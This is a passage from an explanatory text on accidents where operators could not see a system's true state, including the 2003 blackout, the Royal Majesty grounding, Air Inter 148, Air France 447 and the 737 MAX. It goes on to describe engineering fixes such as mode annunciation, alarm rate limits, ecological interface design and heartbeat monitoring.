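Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on a program called the Alarm and Event Processing Routine to give them visual and audible indications of events on their system, according to IT World Canada. The program failed during the largest blackout in North American history. EE Power's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* reports that employees did not know the software monitoring their lines was not working. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a fault in software compiled from four million lines of code.

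The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy's reliability operator was concerned about low voltages by 13:13 Eastern time that day and asked for more voltage support. Dispatchers agreed that voltages were low but considered them consistent with past experience. They had got used to an abnormal reading, as people had with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island.

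FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station then shut down unexpectedly, and three high-capacity lines short-circuited against trees that the company had not trimmed. When a line fails, the power it was carrying shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The loss of another line, Sammis-Star, cut the 345-kilovolt path from eastern to northern Ohio and set off a cascade of failures through neighbouring systems. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that the blackout affected about 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario.

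The first of the five conditions failed here because the alarm display no longer tracked the grid. The operators had no alarm to notice or misunderstand. They also lacked information about whether the alarm system itself was working, which a regular signal that the program was still running could have provided.

Investigators differed over how much weight to give the software failure. The Task Force's interim report, quoted by IT World Canada, said it "may have contributed significantly". In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability body, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, along with a tree touching a line. In its view, the causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations.

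These two positions are compatible. The software failure explains why the operators received no alarms, but not why the company had no effective way of discovering that its alarms had failed, or why trees were touching the lines. NERC's account is more useful for prevention, because software will fail again and an organisation can plan for that. Still, the missing alarms mattered a great deal on the day, when the operators had to make decisions about a grid they could not properly see.

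The Task Force also shifted its emphasis beyond the display. Its earlier list of causes had three groups, starting with FirstEnergy's inadequate situational awareness. The abstract of its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists four and puts inadequate understanding of the system first. The others include poor tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the reliability coordinator, which monitors a wider area of the grid. An outside overseer is most useful when the operator's own display has failed, but the coordinator could not see the grid well enough either.

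Working alarms would not have kept the trees off the power lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators found FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. Even an operator who had seen every line fail would have had to deliberately black out some customers, based on a prediction, to protect everyone else.

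### The *Royal Majesty*, 9–10 June 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a false position on its main display and an alarm that could not sound. It left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the following night near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers believed they were 17 nautical miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the cost of repairs and lost revenue at about $7 million.

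About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at 13:11. Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This estimate did not account for wind or current. The wind was from the east-northeast, and the ship drifted slowly west of its course.

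The receiver indicated the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total and by showing the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution. The letters were much smaller than the position figures, and the screen, about three inches high, was in a chart room behind the officers' console. The receiver could also trigger a loud external alarm, but whoever installed it had not connected one.

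The GPS receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot did not check that marking. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any equipment using its data would check. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions or none at all. The autopilot therefore treated the receiver's estimated positions as satellite fixes and plotted them on the officers' radar map, where the ship appeared to be exactly on course.

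The autopilot did have an alarm for bad position data. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position, d, compared this with the position from the receiver, g, and sounded a loud alarm if

|g − d| > 200 metres

While the receiver had satellite signals, g was close to the ship's true position, so comparing it with d could reveal drift. Once the receiver lost the signals, it calculated g from the same compass and speed log that the autopilot used for d, and the difference between them stayed near zero however far the ship drifted. In the observability test, the receiver then added only a duplicate row to the matrix, which does not raise its rank.

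Comparing GPS with Loran-C, an independent navigation system on board that uses radio stations on land, would have exposed the error. Off Bermuda, the officers expected the two to agree only to within about a mile. But the ship drifted 17 miles off course in about 33 hours, or roughly half a knot, and at that rate the discrepancy would have exceeded a mile after two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them a mile apart. Assuming a steady drift, they should have differed by about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the two.

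The officers did plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. But they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the radar map. Meanwhile, the evidence outside the window was accumulating:

| Time, 10 June | Sign | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the lane's entrance buoy should be | The chief officer took it for the buoy without seeing it in the glare. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck far to the west. |
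| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more. |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship well west of the lane | Nobody is known to have acted on it. |
| About 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged it and did nothing more. |
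| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | The second officer switched to manual steering. |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

The second officer later said he had reported a buoy he had not seen because the GPS showed the ship on track and the radar might have missed the buoy. He trusted the display and discounted the missing buoy. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display".

The crew's experience with the equipment may have encouraged this. Buildings or the ship's own structure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The receiver then chirped and showed the same small letters, but the radar map also jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded, so the officers learned to wait for the loud alarm. The NTSB calls this habit "primary/backup inversion", a term from the cockpit automation researchers Wiener and Curry. People come to depend on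 a backup warning and stop checking the primary one. The habit had worked for three years before that voyage.

Nobody noticed the small letters that correctly showed the receiver's state, and the more noticeable map did not track the ship. The lookouts' reports, some made nearly two hours before the grounding, reached an officer who could have acted, but he did not understand them. The captain could also have acted, and he repeatedly asked about the buoys, but a false answer kept the crucial information from him.

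Of the three accidents, this is the one a better display would most clearly have prevented. The NTSB found that a connected external alarm, or an internal one that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. Much later, the depth sounder's alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning. It was supposed to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still on the zero setting used in harbour.

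The ship's owner had never bought formal training on the system for the officers, and the second officer did not report honestly. Better alarms would not have fixed either problem. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the officers' over-reliance on automation, their inadequate training, the equipment's design and the second officer's inaction. It also judged that ordinary watchkeeping, such as identifying buoys by sight, could have prevented the grounding even with the faulty position on the screen.

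An automatic logger on the rear wall of the bridge recorded course and speed from the GPS receiver, and its entries showed the failure from the start. From 13:11 on the first day, the logged speed stuck at 12.7 knots, and the logged course alternated between due north and 197 degrees while the ship was steering 336 degrees. Investigators later used this record to work out when the antenna had failed.

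## What happened when pilots could not see what the automation was doing?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a false position on their screen, but airline pilots have sometimes lost track of which mode the automation was in or what it would do next even when their instruments were accurate.

Airliners that entered service in the 1980s gave pilots many more modes to keep track of. Their flight management system (FMS) can fly most of a route once the pilots have entered it. Pilots can enter the whole route through a keyboard, or set individual targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on a separate panel. They can make the system change altitude in at least five ways. The system also changes modes without a command from the pilots, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed.

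Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that automation that can change modes by itself has changed the kinds of mistake people make. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. Someone using a word processor can make a mode error, but the program then waits for the next keystroke. A flight management system (FMS) keeps flying the aircraft, so pilots can also err by doing nothing when it changes modes by itself. To avoid this, they need mode awareness, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour.

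### Pilots' surprises with the flight management system

The researcher Earl Wiener found that pilots in automated cockpits most often asked three questions: What is it doing? Why did it do that? What will it do next? These are close to the three levels of the SAT model, which Chen and colleagues published 25 years later. Wiener also surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

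To find out how the automation surprised pilots, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, the modes that manage climbs and descents. In 25 of these, the pilots said they could not follow how the system calculated its path. Another 54 reports concerned data entry, largely because the airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software. In 28 reports, the system had changed modes without a command.

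One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point on their map where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, although every part of the system was working as designed.

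Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a 737-300 simulator, on an hour's flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Questions about unusual situations, or about what the system would do next, gave much worse results:

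| Question or task | Pilots who answered fully |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Which two mode indications to expect during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| How the aircraft holds its speed in one common type of descent | 9 of 20 |

During takeoff, the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust, and below 64 knots it pushes the thrust levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back. So a pilot who aborts at 40 knots must disconnect the autothrottle first. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

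The simulator also showed how hard it is to notice something that disappears. Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars then disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

Sarter and Woods blamed weak display feedback and gaps in pilots' knowledge of the system. Each makes the other worse, because a pilot who cannot see what the automation is doing has little chance to learn from experience how it works. One pilot said after the test, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such gaps can stay hidden because pilots keep to a few familiar methods.

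Only 15 percent of the pilots answered the survey, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The pilots in the simulator were volunteers, and they described how they would abort a takeoff without having to do it. Most importantly, they all used the same displays, so the experiment could not show how much pilots would have benefited from better ones. But a later eye-tracking study of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots supports the finding about attention. Those pilots watched the basic flight instruments far more than the mode indications, and often missed automatic mode changes.

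### Air Inter Flight 148, 20 January 1992

An Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

On the A320, the same knob and window set either a rate of descent, in feet per minute, or a flight path angle, in degrees, depending on the mode. The window showed 3,300 feet a minute as "33" and 3.3 degrees as "3.3". Sarter and Woods noted that two such targets sound quite different when a pilot says them aloud but look almost the same on this display. To compare them, multiply the aircraft's ground speed V by the slope of its path:

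rate of descent = V × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of about 820 feet a minute. The same digits entered in the other mode give a rate four times as high.

The captain had worked out the correct angle, 3.3 degrees, while briefing the approach. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the autopilot was almost certainly in rate-of-descent mode. Air Inter's procedures required pilots to select angle mode before the last turn. But the button that did this also changed how they set the aircraft's direction, and the controller was giving them headings to fly. The Commission thought the captain might have put off the change for that reason.

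The Commission could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. Its chapter on the *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the captain either confused the two modes or entered the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control unit was faulty. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) says specifically that confusion between the modes appeared probable.

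The aircraft began its descent at the right place and hit the mountain 58 seconds later. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was amber and at the end of its scale. Roughly half a minute before impact, the captain noticed the aircraft was too fast and extended the airbrakes, which addressed a symptom of the steep descent but not its cause. Sixteen seconds before impact, he said they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend. The co-pilot, who was following their progress towards the runway's centreline, then drew the captain's attention back to that progress.

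The crew could therefore have seen the error on their instruments, and the Commission of Investigation criticised them for not checking. They had skipped many of the required callouts and did not compare their height with their distance from the airport. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320. A late change of plan had also left both pilots busy lining up with the runway.

Still, the Commission of Investigation doubted that any amount of training could guarantee good cross-checking. The navigation screen mapped the aircraft's horizontal position but did not show its vertical path or the high ground below, which helped to explain where the pilots were looking. The Commission recommended displaying the selected rate or angle on the main flight display and showing it in unambiguous units on the control panel.

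Unambiguous units would have helped if the crew had confused the modes, and perhaps if they had entered the wrong value, but not if the control unit was faulty. A ground proximity warning system, which the aircraft did not have, responds to the terrain, so it works whatever the cause of the descent. It would have given the crew a last chance to avoid the crash, though late in the descent.

### Air France Flight 447, 1 June 2009

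An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to "alternate law".

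A control law is the rule by which an aircraft's computers turn movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. In the A330's normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Alternate law removes this protection, so the same pull on the stick can cause a stall.

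The crew had a message about the change, and one pilot read the words "alternate law" aloud. But the pilot at the controls kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. The A330 did not show pilots the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have confirmed the stall directly. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either thought the warnings were false or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast.

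The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, just after the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, which reproduces an early BEA note, explains that the aircraft's systems reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, as recovery required, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

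Rejecting the readings was reasonable, because an angle-of-attack sensor is unreliable in such slow air. The flaw was that the system treated the lack of a valid reading as if the aircraft were not stalled. The alarm was therefore silent both in normal flight and in a stall so deep that the system rejected the readings. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended it.

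This reversal may have confused the crew, including the captain, who arrived as the noise stopped, but it cannot explain how the accident began, because the crew had already failed to respond to a clear and accurate warning for almost a minute. Flying magazine summarised the BEA's findings as mostly about training and what crews had come to expect. The BEA called for more realistic simulators and exercises, better flight instruments, and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speed.

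An angle-of-attack display and a stall warning that lasted as long as the stall would have given the pilots a better chance of understanding what was wrong. They would still have needed to fly a large jet by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and neither change would have taught them to do that.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS.

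MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor reading stayed falsely high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

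Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could have seen its effect in the cockpit, where two large trim wheels turn whenever the stabiliser moves. But the wheels also turn when a pilot uses the trim switches, when the autopilot adjusts the trim, and when an older function called speed trim operates. The pilots therefore could not tell from a turning wheel what was moving it, or whether it should be moving.

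The crews were confused even before MCAS activated. Soon after takeoff, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. A 737 MAX pilot quoted in *MAX Saga Spotlights Flight-Deck Human Factors* said that the shaker's noise could cover the sound of the trim wheel, and that MCAS was harder to recognise because it did not run continuously. That is one pilot's opinion, but it fits the difficulty Sarter and Woods described, because the crews had to find the one relevant change among several more conspicuous ones.

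Another alert should have warned the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, about one in five. Boeing found the error in 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until after the first crash. The alert would not have shown which sensor was wrong or that MCAS was relying on it. It might have been more useful to the mechanics, who worked on the Lion Air aircraft repeatedly in the days before the crash without finding the bad sensor.

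### How much could a better display have changed?

In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency" and draw lessons from them for nuclear plants. Endsley similarly called confusion about automation a central problem on the aircraft, in a recording that the radio reporter Schaper included in a story.

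Others put more weight on the pilots' skill, and some evidence supports them. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They didn't know about MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and finished the flight by hand. A safety case cannot rely on a third pilot being there, however. The crew's written report also did not mention the stick shaker or that they had switched off the trim, so the next crew took off without knowing what had worked.

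The Ethiopian accident is harder to explain by a lack of transparency. Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the fault and the correct response after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still near takeoff thrust, and the force of the air on the stabiliser made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing what the automation was doing did not give them the physical means to undo it. Better management of the aircraft's speed might have made the wheel possible to turn. The NTSB later criticised the Ethiopian investigators for giving the crew's actions too little attention.

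Endsley argued in testimony to Congress that blaming pilots does nothing to correct the design flaws behind an accident. Her argument holds even if a more skilled crew would have survived. Airlines cannot ensure that their best pilots are flying when a sensor fails, but a design change protects every crew.

The single-sensor design explains more about the crashes than either training or displays. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not operate if they disagree, and it acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. With these changes, neither crew would have had to diagnose anything. Transparency towards pilots was a second line of defence, and it mattered so much because Boeing had omitted the first, a check between sensors. Designers and certifiers could have identified this weakness from the design years before any pilot encountered it.

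### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which meant it could act shortly after takeoff. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

The FAA officials who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness learned that MCAS now worked at low speed, but the FAA group that decided what pilots had to be taught did not. Without this information, the group agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

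Commercial pressure helps explain why. Boeing designed the MAX to differ as little as possible from the previous 737, which reduced both the certification work and the training that airlines had to pay for. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Adding a new function to the manual could have put those savings at risk. This pressure gave Boeing a motive for showing regulators and pilots less, so it is consistent with the explanation based on transparency.

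The NTSB examined how the FAA had certified the design, because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. In September 2019 it reported that Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it promptly. Boeing had checked this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move. It had not simulated a failed sensor, so its test pilots had only that movement to interpret, while the accident crews had to deal with the stick shaker and other alerts at the same time. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test such assumptions with all the alerts that a failure would produce.

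*Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2019), a report for Congress, describes the wider reviews that followed. Several questioned delegation, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the certification work. Elias notes that European regulators use similar methods. Delegation makes the regulator's view of a design depend on people whose employer wants it approved, but without delegation the FAA would have to hire and keep many more engineers.

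Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. If a system can command a safety-critical function without the crew's instruction, as MCAS can, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. The act also set a December 2022 deadline, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system helped pilots sort urgent warnings from less urgent ones.

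Boeing missed the deadline with the last two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10. Congress exempted them that month, but required the whole MAX family to have a further source of angle-of-attack data, which the aircraft calculates from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft must have both from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and those already in service from three years after. The 737-10 was still uncertified at the end of 2025, so US law will not require the changes on any MAX now carrying passengers before the end of 2028.

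## How do engineers make a system's state visible?

Engineers know how to fix most of the display failures in these accidents, and regulators legally require several of the fixes. Each fix addresses a particular failure, so a cockpit or control room needs many of them, and each adds something to look at, pay for and maintain.

### Measuring the condition itself

In November 1980 the NRC issued NUREG-0737, a list of changes that US reactors had to make after Three Mile Island. One item dealt with the misleading lamp by requiring a control room indication for every relief and safety valve, based on either a position sensor or the flow in the discharge pipe. NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the matching federal regulation as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

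A measured position is most useful when the panel compares it with the command. If c is the commanded position, p is the measured position and T is the longest time the valve should take to move, the panel can sound an alarm when

c ≠ p for longer than T

For a valve that normally closes in two seconds, T might be four seconds. An alarm like this would have exposed the stuck valve at Three Mile Island almost at once.

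Operators cannot tell from the comparison whether the valve or the sensor is at fault. In a 1993 standard, the US Department of Energy warned that a fault in the sensor, the signal path or the lamp can make a valve indicator wrong, and that some of these faults had gone unnoticed for a long time. It told staff double-checking a valve to go and look at it, unless radiation or another hazard prevented them.

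Even a correct valve lamp would not have shown the operators how much water covered the core. The NRC therefore required an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" that the core was not getting enough cooling. Under its definition of "unambiguous", the instruments had to detect poor cooling whatever the cause, whether pumps were driving a mixture of steam and water past the fuel or still water was boiling away. They also had to be unaffected by unrelated events, give advance warning, and cover the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The pressuriser gauge did not meet this standard, because its reading rose while the core was losing water.

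The NRC also dealt with instruments that had gone off scale. Temperature sensors at the top of the core had to read up to at least 1,800°F. Pressure gauges for the containment building had to reach three times its design pressure if it was concrete and four times if it was steel, without anyone having to switch scales.

### Announcing modes and mode changes

Aviation regulators had already dealt with a similar confusion between command and state. A 1977 rule, which survives in the FAA's *Flight director systems* (2022), required an indication of the current mode of the instrument that shows pilots where to steer. The position of the selector switch did not count. A switch shows which mode the pilot selected, and the system may have changed modes since.

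The current rule for autopilots and related systems, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, keeps the ban on relying on switch position. It also requires an indication of three things besides the current mode:

- armed modes, which will engage when some condition is met, such as reaching a chosen altitude
- transitions from one mode to another
- reversions, in which the system drops back to another mode by itself.

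Many airliners also draw a box around a new mode for about ten seconds to attract attention. The Boeing 747-400 does this, yet the pilots in the eye-tracking study still often missed automatic mode changes. The requirement to display modes therefore does not ensure that pilots notice them.

A broader rule, section 25.1302, followed in 2013. According to the Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, it aimed to reduce errors caused by cockpit design and to let crews detect and manage their own errors. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires equipment behavior to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene. Manufacturers must also make pilots aware of how their actions affect the aircraft, "if awareness is required for safe operation".

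That condition gives the manufacturer and the regulator a lot of discretion in deciding what pilots need to know. Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals shows how harmful a wrong decision can be. The rule can prevent such a mistake only if the people applying it have an accurate account of what the equipment does and how it can fail.

### Rationing alarms

An alarm system can report every fault correctly and still be useless if operators cannot keep up with it. The alerting rule for airliners, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must respond:

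| Alert | The crew must | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | know and act immediately | red |
| Caution | know immediately and act later | amber or yellow |
| Advisory | know, and perhaps act later | anything except red or green |

Cockpit warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, for example through a light and a sound. Each alert must stop when the condition that triggered it ends. Designers must also prevent unnecessary alerts and give crews a way to silence a faulty one that interferes with flying. The silencing control must be hard to operate by accident or reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert has been silenced.

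Factories and power plants have numerical benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. A widely used guide, EEMUA 191, comes from a British-based association of companies that use engineering equipment. It rates the average number of alarms during steady operation as follows:

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
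| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

For the first ten minutes after a major upset, EEMUA considers fewer than 10 alarms manageable, 20 to 100 hard to cope with, and more than 100 definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day for each operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. No more than about 1 percent of ten-minute periods should contain over 10 alarms. It also suggests making roughly 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high, because operators can't tell which alarms matter most if most of them are high priority.

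These benchmarks are engineering judgements, and the right alarm rate depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. If each takes two minutes, one alarm every ten minutes takes up a fifth of an operator's time, and one every minute would occupy two operators full-time.

False alarms matter even when the total is manageable. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the hours without one. By Bayes' rule,

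P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

About ten in eleven alarms are then false, even though the detector has excellent specifications. Operators who learn to doubt it are responding to its actual record. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.1 percent, about half of the alarms would be real.

Engineers reduce the number of alarms in several ways. They can set an alarm to start at 100 degrees and clear only below 95, so a reading that hovers around 100 does not set it off repeatedly. They can let operators "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, after which it returns. They can also suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that someone has deliberately stopped.

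Automatic alarm suppression is risky because it depends on the system detecting its own state correctly. If the logic treats a command to stop a pump as proof that the pump has stopped, it has the same flaw as the lamp at Three Mile Island. A similar error silenced the stall warning on Air France Flight 447.

### Showing how readings relate to one another

Alarms and mode displays mostly cover events that designers anticipated. Ecological interface design, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help operators with events that nobody anticipated. The designer analyses the physical laws and purposes that constrain the plant, then displays the readings as a graphic that visibly changes shape when a constraint is broken.

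An invented tank shows why this might help. Conservation of mass requires that

A × (rate of change of level) = inflow − outflow

where A is the area of the water's surface. The tank has an area of 10 square metres, and its meters show 20 litres a second flowing in and 20 flowing out. The level should be constant, but it is falling by 36 centimetres an hour, which means that a litre a second is escaping somewhere. After ten minutes the level has dropped only 6 centimetres, and all three readings may still be within their normal limits. A display that draws inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line, with the trend in the level alongside, shows the mismatch. The operator doesn't need to have heard of this particular leak.

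The same idea could have shown the operators at Three Mile Island that their coolant was boiling. A saturation monitor, which US plants added after the accident, calculates

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − current temperature

Water boils at about 650°F under 2,200 pounds per square inch, so coolant at 580°F has a margin of 70 degrees before it boils. At 1,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 567°F, so the margin for coolant at the same temperature is minus 13 degrees.

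In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the approach on licensed operators. Six crews from a boiling-water reactor used a full-scale simulator of their own plant with three kinds of display: computer versions of the plant's original panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and ecological displays. All three had the same alarms. Some scenarios contained faults that the plant's procedures covered, and others contained faults that they could not resolve. An expert gave each operator up to three points for each desirable action on a list chosen in advance.

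The ecological displays gave a clear advantage only in monitoring for an unanticipated fault before the first alarm. Differences elsewhere were negligible, and averaged over all situations, the type of display had no significant effect (p = 0.41). The interaction between display, scenario type and phase was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores, after adjustment for workload.

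An advantage in early detection fits the theory well, because early detection leaves the most time to act. But Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help crews deal with unanticipated faults after the alarm, and the displays did not help there. The evidence is also thin, because only the turbine side of the plant had ecological displays. The results therefore cover six turbine operators, each of whom faced an unanticipated fault with those displays only once. An earlier study by Jamieson, with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator, supported many of the laboratory findings in favour of the approach. The nuclear industry had not widely adopted the approach by 2008, and Lau and colleagues thought the shortage of realistic tests was one reason.

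### Making a dead monitor obvious

If a monitor can stop without anyone noticing, something else has to check that it is running. The simplest method is a heartbeat, a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, a separate device raises an alarm. Similarly, a time stamp shows how old a single reading is. An operator who sees "Line voltage 345 kilovolts, 14:02" at 14:40 can tell that the reading is out of date, but without the time it would look current.

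The designer has to choose how many missed heartbeats should trigger the alarm. Suppose a program sends one every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. An alarm that sounds after a single miss will go off falsely about 173 times a day. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every two months and still detects a real failure within 15 seconds. If the losses come in bursts, as they often do on real networks, false alarms will be more frequent.

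A heartbeat proves only that the part of the program that sends it is working. The part that raises alarms might freeze while another part keeps sending heartbeats. For a stronger test, engineers can introduce a harmless artificial fault every few minutes and check that the corresponding alarm reaches the operator's screen, which covers the whole path from sensor to display.

A watchdog timer goes further by acting on the failure. It counts down, preferably in separate hardware, and working software keeps resetting it. If the software hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. An older method, which needs no software, is to wire an alarm so that a steady current keeps it silent and a cut cable or lost power supply sets it off. With this wiring, a missing or faulty connection would have set off the GPS alarm on the *Royal Majesty*.

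Operators also need to know when someone has deliberately disabled a safeguard. The NRC lists a separate requirement for "Bypass and Inoperable Status Indication", a display of which safety systems are switched off or unable to work. This requirement applies to faults such as the closed emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island.

### Recording state for investigators

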